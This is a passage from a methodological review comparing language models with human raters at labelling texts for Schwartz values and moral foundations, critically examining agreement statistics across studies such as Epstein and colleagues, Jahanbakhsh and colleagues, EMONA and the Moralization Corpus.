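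The comprehensibility filter has the opposite effect, because it removes posts that GPT-4o could not follow but some people might have understood. On a balanced sample of 158 posts, the filter's decisions matched the majority judgment of three of the paper's authors only 70 percent of the time. Both effects also apply to the second paper, which takes its posts from the same set.

### Agreement among people and with GPT-4o

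Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For each post, they ranked the nineteen values by one rater's scores, ranked them again by another's, and correlated the two rankings. They then averaged the correlations over 1,496 posts that they had kept out of all training.

| Individual ratings compared with | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, off the shelf | 0.165 |
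| One other person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on consensus ratings | 0.294 |
| Personalised model | 0.334 |

All of these correlations are low. Epstein and colleagues consider the measure very conservative, because most scores are 0 and a small change in one score can move a value past many others in rank. If two raters each give a single 1, on different values, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree on seventeen of the nineteen values. If either rater gives 0 to everything, the correlation is undefined and the pair is excluded, even if both raters gave all 0s and so agreed completely. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing which raters agree better than for judging how good the agreement is.

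Raters sometimes disagree because they read the same post differently. One post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher. One rater thought it expressed caring and dependability, because it is important to thank those who inspire us, while another thought it was about the player's success. Raters also seem to project their own values onto posts. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and societal security, raters who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it. Epstein and colleagues conclude that there isn't always a single correct label, much as Hoover and colleagues argued for moral foundations. That seems right for posts like this one, though with such a lenient gate, some of the disagreement may be plain misunderstanding.

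### The personalised model

If readers differ in consistent ways, a model that accounts for how a particular person reads posts should predict that person's ratings better. Epstein and colleagues built such a model in two stages.

First, they fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict the crowd's average scores, using the 600 posts with the most agreement out of 1,000 that had more than six raters. Second, they adjusted its predictions to each participant. Participants had also rated 25 calibration items, each pairing a post with one value. For one item, they rated how far "getting the nice plates out for the holidays" expresses pleasure. For each of the nineteen values, the team trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict a person's rating from the fine-tuned model's scores for the post and the person's 25 calibration answers.

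The final correlation, 0.334, is 66 percent higher than the correlation between two people (0.201) and 28 percent higher than the correlation between one person and the average of the others (0.260). Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, before any personalisation. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.165 to 0.294, roughly the same as one person's correlation with the average of eight or more other raters. The calibration answers added the last 0.04.

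Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4o how these raters tend to score each value, as well as how to interpret posts. People gave humility an average of 1.35 even on posts where GPT-4o had found little of it, and personal security only 0.21. A system that had learned only these averages could put humility near the top and personal security near the bottom for every post, and its scores would probably still correlate with those of individual raters. Scoring such a system would show how much of the 0.294 reflects the content of the posts.

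The gain from personalisation might be smaller for someone who had answered only the calibration items. Epstein and colleagues held out posts rather than participants, so the forests were trained on the same participants' ratings of other posts, around 17 posts each on average. Nearly everyone has a unique pattern of 25 answers on the seven-point scale, so a forest could partly learn to identify individuals.

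A model can beat the human figure without understanding a person better than another person could, because the human raters reported their own readings rather than predicting anyone else's. For a fairer human baseline, researchers could show people someone's calibration answers and ask them to guess how that person rated a new post.

### The same ratings scored by error

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues needed value labels to re-rank social media feeds, so that users could ask for more caring or less dominance. They checked their labeller on the posts from this dataset that had at least four raters (4,503 posts according to their appendix, 4,562 according to the main text). They compared GPT-4o's score for each value with the average of the raters, and each rater's score with the average of the others.

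| Error against the average (0 to 6 scale) | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error | 1.45 | 1.74 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.95 | 1.07 |

GPT-4o had a lower mean absolute error than a single person on fourteen values, tied on the two self-direction values, and had a higher error on stimulation, achievement and personal security. (The paper's main text lists hedonism instead of personal security, but the detailed results show GPT-4o ahead on hedonism.) Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, and by that measure GPT-4o did worse only on personal security.

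*Alexandria* (2025), an earlier feed-ranking project by some of the same researchers, found a similar gap on twelve values from other theories. Five people rated 30 posts per value on a scale from 0 to 2. The language model's mean absolute error was 0.45 and a single person's was 0.61.

It is easy to get a low mean absolute error when most scores are near 0. The averages in the screening table suggest that people's typical score in this dataset is probably about 0.8, since most posts belong in the lower column for any one value. A rater who gave every post 0 on every value would then have a mean absolute error of about 0.8, which is better than both GPT-4o and the average person and about level with the fine-tuned model, for which Epstein and colleagues report 0.76. The clearest case is dominance, where people's average score, and so the all-zero rater's error, lies between 0.37 and 0.47,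 while GPT-4o's error was 0.60. The all-zero rater would do worse on root-mean-square error, because it would be far off whenever people saw a value strongly. The root-mean-square errors of 1.45 and 1.74 are therefore the better evidence for GPT-4o.

### How many people the model is worth

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives a formula for how far averaging reduces raters' error. When k raters estimate a group's average view and a study averages their answers, the expected squared error is

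μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias the raters share, V is the variance of one rater's answers around that bias, and γ is the correlation between the raters' deviations. Adding raters shrinks only the last term.

People have no bias relative to their own average, so if their deviations are independent, one person's squared error is V. Squaring the 1.74 above gives 3.03, but part of that is noise in the average of the other raters. With about six raters per post, V is about 2.5. Removing the same kind of noise from GPT-4o's squared error leaves about 1.7. The average of two people would have a squared error of about 1.3. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o is more accurate than one crowdworker but less accurate than the average of two.

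Under the formula, switching the target from the average rating to an individual's adds the same V to the model's squared error and to the person's, so GPT-4o would keep its lead. The conflict between the papers therefore can't be explained by GPT-4o being better at predicting the average rating than individual ratings.

### Why the two results can both hold

Both papers use GPT-4o and a scale from 0 to 6, but their comparisons differ in most other ways. The first column is based on the assumption that the off-the-shelf model used the screening prompt, which seems likely.

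| | Scored by rank correlation | Scored by error |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | None | Two |
| A value counts if the post | Supports or opposes it | Supports it |
| Posts | 1,496 held-out posts | 4,503 posts with at least four raters |
| Compared with | Each individual rater | The average of the raters |
| What the statistic rewards | Putting the 19 values in the right order | Giving each value a score close to the average |
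| Who does better | A person (0.201 to 0.165) | GPT-4o (1.45 to 1.74) |

The choice of posts probably matters least, because the filter on the number of raters keeps 86 percent of the dataset and does not select for agreement.

The statistics can give conflicting results even for the same labels. Suppose all the other raters of a post give the scores in the first column below. A generous rater ranks the values in the same order but scores each two points higher. A cautious rater scores every value close to 2, the average score.

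| | Other raters | Generous rater | Cautious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Universal concern | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Humility | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Achievement | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tradition | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean absolute error | | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Root-mean-square error | | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rank correlation | | 1 | 0 |

The cautious rater has the lower error by both measures but cannot tell which values the post expresses most. Epstein and colleagues chose rank correlation partly to avoid penalising people for using the scale differently, as the generous rater does here. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' measure does penalise them, so some of the human error of 1.74 comes from raters who agreed about a post but used different numbers.

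How cautiously GPT-4o scored depends on the prompt. It was not cautious in the screening run, where it gave scores of 4 and above when people averaged 1.57. The feed-ranking labeller was probably much more cautious. Its two worked examples score 31 of the 38 values as 0, and when Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later ran it on 212,663 posts, it gave each value a 0 on most of them. In this dataset, giving many zeros keeps scores near the average.

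The prompts differ in other ways that could have lowered the rank correlation. For example, a post that mocks a dress code opposes conformity to rules. GPT-4o should score conformity high under the screening prompt and 0 under the feed-ranking prompt. If most people counted only support for a value, the screening prompt would have ranked the wrong values highest for many critical or sarcastic posts. The feed-ranking labeller also received each post's images and link descriptions.

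Either the change of statistic or the change of prompt could explain the reversal on its own. Computing the rank correlation for the feed-ranking labels would separate the two. If it came out above 0.201, the prompt would be the main cause. Until then, the two papers together support only the fairly narrow conclusion that GPT-4o, prompted with examples, estimates the crowd's average score for a value better than one crowdworker does. There is no good evidence that it can tell which values stand out in a post as well as a crowdworker can.

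### What the labels are good enough for

To rank a feed, the labeller mainly has to find the posts that express a value strongly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with 141 X users. Each user saw two versions of their own feed, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value the user held strongly, and had to say which contained more of that value. They chose correctly in 76 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was 100 percent for preservation of nature but only 47 percent for interpersonal conformity. The overall result is good evidence that the highest scores reflect differences that ordinary readers can recognise. However, the task is easier than labelling, because each ranked feed showed only the top 20 of about 270 posts.

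Other uses depend on the order of the values within one text. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, adapted a chatbot's advice to each user's values and had GPT-4o-mini rate the values the advice expressed. To justify using a model as the rater, they cite the finding that models come closer to the consensus than individual people do. But their main measure of success is the rank correlation between the user's values and the values in the advice, and off-the-shelf GPT-4o had done worse than people on rank correlation. They note that rank correlation does not reflect how large the differences between values are, and add a second measure that does.

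Poole and Jahanbakhsh checked their rater against people. Fifty-one participants each rated ten pieces of advice on six values, which gave 3,060 pairs of human and model scores with a correlation of 0.48. This is much higher than 0.165, but it pools scores across all the texts, and a classifier had marked half of the six values rated for each text as irrelevant. A rater who could only separate relevant values from irrelevant ones would still get a positive correlation. The advice was also written by a language model, often with instructions to stress particular values, which probably makes it easier to label than posts on X. Without a figure for how well two participants agreed with each other, we can't tell from the 0.48 whether GPT-4o-mini matches a human rater on this task.

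## Schwartz values in interviews and short situations

Researchers who label texts for Schwartz values have to decide how many values a rater may name. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023), three people answered yes or no for each of 54 values on every argument, so an argument could have any number of values. Other studies ask for the three leading values, or for just one. Models often name more values than people do, and a fixed number hides this difference. It also makes raters choose between values that a text may express equally strongly.

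### The three leading values in twelve interviews

In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) used 12 interviews from China, each about two hours long, in which residents talked about their hopes, anxieties and families. For each interview, six experts, including anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, each picked the most prominent values from a list of 58. Kostina and colleagues mapped these to the ten basic values and used the experts' votes to choose three reference values per interview. The experts often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389.

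The study measured the human ceiling by comparing each expert with the combined choice of the others. Four open-weight models did the task in eight ways, combining each of four prompts with either the whole transcript or pieces of about 5,000 tokens. The last two columns of the table concern uncertainty.

| | Top three (F1) | Order (RBO) | Typical spread | Match with experts' spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
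| One expert | 0.582 | 0.520 | 0.252 | |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.566 | 0.371 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.521 | 0.347 | 0.147 | 0.328 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 0.503 | 0.304 | 0.280 | 0.379 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8B) | 0.249 | 0.179 | 0.254 | 0.309 |

When both lists contain three values, F1 is the share of values that match. On average, an expert therefore shared 1.75 of three values with the other experts, and Qwen3 got 1.70 right. Picking three of the ten values at random would give 0.9 matches on average, or an F1 of 0.30. The DeepSeek model scored below this chance level, perhaps because it sometimes produced garbled output.

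Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also compares the order of two lists, giving more weight to the top ranks. Qwen3 does nearly as well as an expert at identifying the top three values but trails by 15 points on their order. The experts apparently agreed most on the top value, and the models often ranked a different one first.

All four models also named security much more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models may have detected something the experts missed, or that training may have biased the models towards security. The interviews alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

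Combining three models by vote raised F1 by about 9.5 points over the average single model. But that average includes the weak DeepSeek model, and adding the gain to it gives an F1 of about 0.555, slightly below Qwen3 alone. Voting seems to have helped more with the order, where adding the gain to the average gives about 0.41, compared with 0.37 for Qwen3 and 0.52 for an expert.

Twelve interviews with three reference values each provide only 36 values to find. Qwen3 fell short of an expert by about half a value across the whole set, and Llama by about two. If we treat the interviews as independent, the expert F1 has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the study can't rank the three better models or show whether any of them equals an expert. The gap in how well they ordered the values is more likely to be real, but the experts' RBO has a standard error of about 9 points. The firmest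 finding is that the three larger models did much better than random guessing, but naming the same three common values for every interview might also beat random guessing comfortably.

### Whether the models were unsure where the experts were

Kostina and colleagues also tested whether models' choices vary most on the values that experts disagree about most. For each value, they measured how much choices varied between experts and how much a model's choices varied between prompts. They then ranked the values by each measure and correlated the rankings.

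Qwen3 had the highest correlation, at 0.457. Its choices varied less than the experts', and Llama's varied even less, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. The DeepSeek model's choices varied by almost exactly the same amount as the experts', but largely on different values.

Even the moderate correlations may overstate how well the models detect ambiguity. If neither the experts nor the model ever choose hedonism for an interview, both have zero variation on it, which raises the correlation even though there was no uncertainty to detect. A stricter test would include only values that at least one expert chose. Variation between prompts also differs from disagreement between people with different training, so a model could choose the same values across prompts and still rate two values as close if asked.

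### One label for each short situation

In Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, each text has exactly one reference value. The dataset has 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Nobody wrote them to express a particular value, but the selection had much the same effect:

1. The team collected 70,649 texts, mostly messages on sensitive topics and messages rated inappropriate.
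2. ValueLlama, a model specialised in identifying values, labelled them. GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again and could answer "none".
3. The two models chose the same value for 14,516 texts, about a third of those that both had labelled.
4. For each value, the team kept the 100 texts with the highest scores, with a limit on how many could come from one source.

Two people from a pool of twelve annotators then labelled each text independently. Each had to choose one value, using a guide with definitions and examples. Their individual choices matched the reference 78.1 percent of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.756), but the two people agreed with each other only 62.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.582).

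The selection removed texts on which the models disagreed or had low scores, but it kept texts on which people disagree. The 78 percent therefore describes the models' labels where they were surest, and it doesn't show that the two models label values better than people do. Selecting on human agreement would reverse the advantage. The two people agreed on 624 texts and chose the reference value on 611 of them, so if only those texts were kept, the human labels would match the models' 98 percent of the time.

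Individual differences in judgment account for the rest of the gap. If two people each match the reference on 78 percent of the texts and depart from it independently, both will match it on about 61 percent, and the observed figure is 61.1 percent. As with the Reddit coders, people who depart from a shared reading in different ways agree with each other less often than with that reading.

Some of the human disagreement may come from the forced choice. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish asking raters for one option from asking them for every option they consider reasonable. Suppose two people both think that a text about free school meals expresses benevolence and universalism equally. If each picks one at random, they will agree only half the time, even though they read the text the same way. A model that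 always picks benevolence will also agree with each of them half the time, so its fixed preference will not show up in the scores. In experiments on toxicity ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual way of validating models against forced choices could select one that performed 34 percent worse than the best alternative. They did not test value labels, but the problem should be at least as common there.

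### How the models compare with the annotators

Chetvergov and colleagues gave the texts to 21 models and analysed the 20 that reliably followed the answer format. The prompt listed the values by name, without definitions, and the models ranked their top three. On average, they put the reference value first for 68.3 percent of the texts and in the top three for 89.2 percent. Google's Gemma-4-26B had the highest first-place rate, at 85.9 percent, followed by Qwen3.6-27B at 80.6 percent.

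Gemma therefore matched the reference labels more often than people did, but other models produced those labels. A more informative test is whether Gemma agreed with a person as often as two people agreed with each other, and the published figures allow a lower limit on Gemma's agreement. A model that always gave the reference label would match a randomly chosen annotator on 78 percent of the texts. Gemma departed from the reference on 14.1 percent of the texts, so even if every departure lost a match, it agreed with a randomly chosen annotator on at least about 64 percent. Two people agreed on 62.4 percent, so Gemma reaches parity by this measure.

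The average model probably does not. Chetvergov and colleagues report the models' accuracy on texts where both annotators chose the reference value and, separately, on texts where at least one did. These figures imply that the average model agreed with a person between 54 and 62 percent of the time. Both results apply only to texts that two other models classified as clear, and this selection probably helps models more than people.

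### Confusions between neighbouring values

A model that roughly understands the values should mostly confuse neighbours on Schwartz's circle. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, Chetvergov and colleagues shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors, keeping the number of errors for each reference value and the number of times each wrong label appeared. Confusions between neighbours made up 50.9 percent of the real errors, compared with 24.4 percent after shuffling. Confusions between opposite values made up only 6.4 percent of the real errors, compared with 10.8 percent after shuffling.

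Eight confusions recurred across models. The table shows four of them, all between neighbouring values, with the share of the reference value's texts that the models mislabelled in each way.

| Reference value | Model's label | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
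| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models also often labelled security as power, its other neighbour on the circle, treating protective control as domination. Achievement is an exception to the neighbour pattern, because models sometimes labelled it as self-direction, which is three places away.

Models sometimes confused universalism, which is care for all people and nature, with benevolence, which is care for those close to oneself. They tended to label demands for equal treatment as benevolence. They chose universalism for only 5.8 percent of the texts, although it was the reference value for 10 percent, and they were usually right when they chose it. This is a kind of labelling threshold that a forced choice doesn't remove, because a model that must give each text one label can still require stronger evidence for some values than for others.

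As a group, the models confuse stimulation and hedonism in both directions, but individual models can err mostly in one direction. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71 percent of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66 percent of the stimulation texts as hedonism. The errors in the table are balanced partly because it combines models with opposite biases, so a researcher who uses one model can't count on its errors cancelling out.

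All eight confusions also appeared in the 611 texts where both people had chosen the reference value, so they are not just a result of doubtful reference labels. But the two people disagreed with each other on 376 texts. A breakdown of those disagreements would show whether people confuse the same neighbouring values. If they do, some of the pattern comes from the label scheme. Even then, the models' one-way confusions would skew label totals. Together they overstated openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and hedonism) by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation (security, conformity and tradition) by 3.0.

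### When any number of values is allowed

Human annotators find no value or only one in most sentences of political writing. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) used a collection of news articles and political manifestos labelled for all nineteen values of the refined theory. In the test portion, annotators gave each sentence 0.58 labels on average. They gave no label to about half of the sentences and more than one to only 6 percent.

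Models give these sentences more labels than human raters do. In a companion paper, *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B gave 1.07 labels per sentence when the prompt defined the values, and 1.50 when it also described the circle and explained that neighbouring values are compatible. The reported micro-F1 scores, 0.273 and 0.264, imply that with definitions alone, Qwen found about 39 percent of the human labels, and about 21 percent of its own labels were right. With the circle, it found about 47 percent, but only 18 percent of its labels were right. Describing the circle seems mainly to have made the model readier to add values.

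Showing the model more of the document didn't help either. In Yeste and Rosso's comparison, Qwen's macro-F1 fell from 0.215 with the sentence alone to 0.171 with the whole document. Adding two short notes about the values, chosen for relevance to the sentence, raised it to 0.241. In a control with the smaller Gemma 3 model, randomly chosen notes helped little or not at all, so the benefit came from explaining the distinctions that mattered for the sentence. These scores are all low, but there is no human baseline to compare them with.

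Errors between neighbouring values are less prominent here than in the forced-choice study. DeBERTa, trained on the same sentences, placed only 19 percent of its wrong labels within two steps of a human label, and 51 percent on the far side of the circle from every human label. The second figure probably includes labels on sentences that raters, who were allowed to choose no value, had left blank. The circle explains little about those errors, because there is no human label to measure distance from.

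*EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar readiness in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which answered yes more than 60 percent of the time when asked about one value at a time. That fell to 40 percent with step-by-step reasoning. The paper's accuracy and F1 scores imply a much lower rate across the whole dataset, so these percentages may describe only some of the questions. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's F1 on the arguments from 0.54 to 0.58, which is consistent with it removing some unnecessary labels.

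A model can assign more labels than people do and still agree with them reasonably well. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded 1,500 written answers about how AI should behave, using a scheme adapted from Schwartz's theory. On a 10 percent sample, the average kappa was 0.49 between two people and 0.55 between a person and a language model. The model assigned more codes, but nine of its ten most frequent codes were also among the human coder's top ten. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the main coder saw its labels before finishing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that this made the coder more alert to at least one category, obedience. The second coder had not seen the model's labels.

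### Two thresholds for the same story morals

Two models can differ in how freely they label as much as a model and a person can. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people from 14 language groups to read summaries of novels and write the moral of each story. They collected 588 human morals and 392 written by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The same two models then labelled all the morals for the ten Schwartz values, using the prompting method from *MoVa*. (The paper's appendix names OpenAI's o4-mini as the labeller where the main text has GPT-4o.)

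| Human-written morals | Labelled by GPT-4o | Labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No value | 35.9% | 4.8% |
| Average number of values | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| Security | 17.3% | 65.1% |
| Self-direction | 16.2% | 42.0% |
| Benevolence | 12.9% | 29.3% |
| Tradition | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Power | 2.7% | 7.3% |

To give a yes/no label, a rater must decide how strongly a text has to suggest a value to count as a yes. The prompt asked whether a moral "involves" each value and left that decision to the model. Gemini labeled the moral "Even in adversity, one can find strength and create something new" as achievement, and GPT-4o did not. Either answer is defensible, because achievement means success through competence, which the moral suggests but doesn't state.

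The two models seem to read the morals in much the same way and differ mainly in their thresholds for assigning a value. Over all 980 morals, Gemini gave about 1.5 more labels per moral than GPT-4o. With ten yes/no decisions per moral, that difference alone forces them to disagree on about 15 percent of the decisions. They disagreed on 14.7 percent, which is the same apart from rounding or small differences in the data. In nearly all the disagreements, therefore, Gemini must have marked a value that GPT-4o did not. Cohen's kappa over all the decisions would still be only about 0.53, because the difference in rates lowers kappa.

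The "no value" share exaggerates the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini because a moral counts as having no value only if it falls below the threshold for all ten values. If the values occurred independently at the rates in the paper, GPT-4o would find no value in about 41 percent of the human morals and Gemini in about 5 percent, close to the observed figures. Security contributes most to the gap. If Gemini had marked security as rarely as GPT-4o did, its "no value" share would have been about 11 percent, again assuming independence.

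The choice of labeller affects conclusions about the morals. Wu and Piper found that human-written morals are more likely than model-written ones to express none of the ten values. This holds with both labellers, but the gap is 33 percentage points with GPT-4o's labels and under 5 with Gemini's. Wu and Piper also report that models under-represent rarer values such as power, achievement and hedonism. Both labellers' results agree for power and hedonism. For achievement, the finding depends on the threshold, since Gemini marked it in 17.3 percent of the model-written morals and 14.3 percent of the human-written ones.

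Wu and Piper use the labels to compare groups of morals and do not treat them as correct answers. They collected no human value labels, so it is unknown whether people would find no value in 5 percent of the human morals, 36 percent or some other share. Human labels for a few hundred morals would give a rough answer. If the model also rated each value on a scale instead of answering yes or no, researchers could set the cut-off for each value so that the model marked it about as often as people do.

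## Labels for events, moralizing passages and roles

The raters described so far labelled whole texts. Some researchers need more detail, such as which event in a news story an author condemns, whether a speaker is using a value to press a demand, or who is wronging whom. For these tasks a rater has to find the relevant words before labelling them, so two raters can disagree about where the moral content is as well as what it is.

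### Moral events in news articles

In *EMONA*, Lei, Miah and colleagues (2024) had five annotators look for moral judgments of events in 400 news articles. They read each article in full and marked every word that names an event, such as "told" or "attacked". They then decided whether the author, or the person quoted, was judging the event morally. If so, they chose one of ten labels, the virtue and vice of each moral foundation. One article quoted a presidential speech, "The time for empty talk is over. Now arrives the hour of action", and they labelled "talk" as cheating and "action" as authority.

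All five annotators and three language models labelled the same 25 articles, which contain 3,194 events. The table gives Cohen's kappa. The last column covers only events already identified as moral.

| | Finding events | Moral or not | Which of ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, average pair | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Two annotators, lowest pair | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 and an annotator | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
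| GPT-3.5 and an annotator | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 (7B) and an annotator | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

GPT-4 agreed with human raters less than they agreed with each other at every step. People found it hardest to judge whether an event is moral, and on that step GPT-4 came within a point of the human pair with the lowest agreement. On the ten labels, it was 17 points below the average human pair.

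Part of that gap probably comes from the annotators' training. They discussed their labels over several rounds until their agreement was stable, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. Each event could have just one label, so raters needed a shared rule for events that fit several. When protesters "attacked" the police, for example, the annotators chose subversion, but a program that Lei and colleagues had trained on the annotators' labels predicted harm. Both labels are reasonable, so an outsider would have trouble guessing the annotators' choice.

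Lei and colleagues also compared each annotator with the majority vote of all five, which gives a higher human score of 0.70 on whether an event is moral. GPT-4's 0.47 is not comparable with that score, because it measures agreement with individual annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models' agreement with three coders rose by 0.08 on average (in Krippendorff's alpha) when the majority label replaced the individual ones. Each EMONA annotator's own label also counted toward the majority, which raises the 0.70.

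The trained program did better than GPT-4 over the whole dataset. Its F1 was 0.64 against GPT-4's 0.60 on whether an event is moral, and 0.40 against 0.31 on the type of judgment. The scores for type are macro-averages, which weight every type equally, so loyalty, betrayal, purity and degradation count for more than a third of the score but make up only 4 percent of the moral events.

### Who does what to whom

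Some schemes also require raters to identify the agent, who performs the moral action, and the patient, who is helped or harmed by it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MOKA*, labelled 5,494 moral events in 474 news articles. The sentence may not mention the patient. For a sentence saying that a court "invalidated" the Defense of Marriage Act, the annotators named same-sex couples as the patient and labelled the event as fairness and care, although the verb sounds negative. To label this event correctly, a rater has to know what the law did.

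When two people labelled an article separately, they agreed more on the agent (alpha 0.77) than on the patient (0.64). GPT-3.5, given worked examples, also did better on the agent, naming exactly the right one 34 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the patient. The best versions of a smaller model trained for the task reached 50 and 32 percent. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the alphas.

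*Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly tested how well models identify which of 54 values each actor in a news event upholds or violates. Among models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.47, Claude Opus 4.5 0.46 and GPT-5.2 0.44. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.13 with prompting alone and 0.55 after further training on the dataset.

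These scores are weak evidence about whether models match people, because models made most of the reference labels and there is no human score on the same task. Several models proposed the values, and strong agreement among them settled 46 percent of the final labels. Further checks by models settled another 45 percent, and people settled the remaining 9 percent. When people later checked a sample, they judged about 84 percent of the values correct. Wrong labels alone can't explain a score of 0.47, since a rater who gave only the correct 84 percent would score 0.91. But the reference may also lack values that a careful reader would add. The trained Llama probably leads partly because it learned the labeling patterns of the models that made the reference.

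### Experts, students and models on moralizing passages

*The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer et al., 2025) defines a moralizing passage as one that uses a moral value to support a demand, as in "We should all stop eating meat because it causes unnecessary suffering to animals." A report that researchers have collected data on child poverty mentions a moral problem but doesn't count, because it contains no demand. The demand can be implicit. For example, the complaint that women still earn less than men, despite a constitutional guarantee of equality, implies that someone should close the gap.

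The corpus has 11,503 short German passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, court reports and Wikipedia discussions. Becker and colleagues compared how three experts, two student assistants and five language models rated 150 of them. The experts were the project lead and two doctoral researchers, each with more than a year on the project. The student assistants had a few months' experience. The models were GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Cohere's Command A and Mistral Small 3.2, each run with seven prompts. The human raters received the same detailed instructions as the models.

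The students labelled 23 to 24 percent of the passages as moralizing, the experts 38 percent on average and the models 59 percent. One of the seven prompts gave only minimal instructions, which led the models to label far too many passages as moralizing. This cannot explain the whole difference, because even if the models had marked every passage with that prompt, they would still average 52 percent with the other six.

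The experts agreed most with one another by both PABAK and Fleiss' kappa. The models agreed with one another about as well as people did. The models' labels were closer to the students' than to the experts'.

The published vote counts and labelling rates give rough figures for two of these comparisons. All five people gave the same answer on 91 passages, split four to one on 28 and split three to two on 31. On average, two people therefore agreed on 80 percent of the passages, which is a PABAK of 0.60 and a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.54. People and models agreed much less. A student who marks 24 percent of the passages and a model that marks 59 percent must disagree on at least 35 percent, so their PABAK cannot exceed about 0.3. The experts agreed with the models even less than the students did.

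Oddly, the students were closer to the models than the experts were, even though the students marked the fewest passages and the models marked the most. If the experts marked everything the students did plus some further passages, this can happen only if the models marked fewer than half of those further passages. So the experts and models both marked more passages than the students, but they seem to have added different ones.

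Becker and colleagues examined the disagreements between people and models. Models often marked passages as moralizing when they used words such as "duty" or "responsibility" descriptively, and most of their misses were demands they failed to recognise, especially implicit ones. The 31 passages that people and models agreed were moralizing usually had plain signs of it, with at least five moral words in 28 and an explicit demand in 25.

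### Which people set the bar

This study has no single standard of human agreement, because a model could match the students and still fall well short of the experts. The two groups read the same instructions but marked quite different shares of the passages. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity with the project, which uses a broader concept of moralizing than the everyday one. If they are right, the experts know things about the concept that are not in the written instructions.

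The students are the fairer comparison for testing whether a model can follow a coding guide as well as a new assistant can, while the experts are the better one for checking whether its labels fit the research team's concept. But the three experts worked on one project and could have learned the same habits from one another, so experts from another group might agree with them less. Small differences between pairings could also be chance, since there were only two students and 150 passages. The PABAK for any one pair of people has a margin of error of about 0.13.

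In the reference labels, 73 of the 150 passages (49 percent) are labelled moralizing, more than the students or the average expert found. One reason is that three experts rechecked the passages first labelled neutral in the test portion of the corpus and found 278 more moralizing ones, which brought the reference closer to the models' rate. Against the reference labels for the full test portion, Command A had a macro-F1 of 0.78 with its best prompt and 0.55 with the minimal one. A team that tests its prompts could therefore do considerably better than the average over all 35 runs.

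Models did worse at marking the exact words that express a value (F1 of at most 0.20) or name a person or group involved (0.20 to 0.28), but there is no human score for comparison. However, two team members gave the demands that the models had extracted or written out an average rating of 4.27 out of 5. Stating a demand may be easier than marking exact words, but a high score is also easier to get when people judge an answer already in front of them.

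### Reviewing a model's suggestions

In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?*, Islam and Goldwasser (2025) had nine people, most of them researchers or graduate students, review GPT-4o's labels for 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. For each tweet, GPT-4o chose a moral foundation (liberty was one of the options) or "none", identified the parties involved, and wrote an explanation. For a tweet calling the Pfizer vaccine blasphemous because its testing used fetal cell lines, the foundation is sanctity, the vaccine is the party doing wrong and Christians are the party wronged. Reviewers clicked "yes" if they agreed and otherwise entered their own answer.

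The reviewers' alpha was 0.979, which Islam and Goldwasser treat as a sign of reliable ratings. By majority vote, the reviewers accepted about 91 percent of GPT-4o's answers, and Islam and Goldwasser treat this figure as GPT-4o's accuracy.

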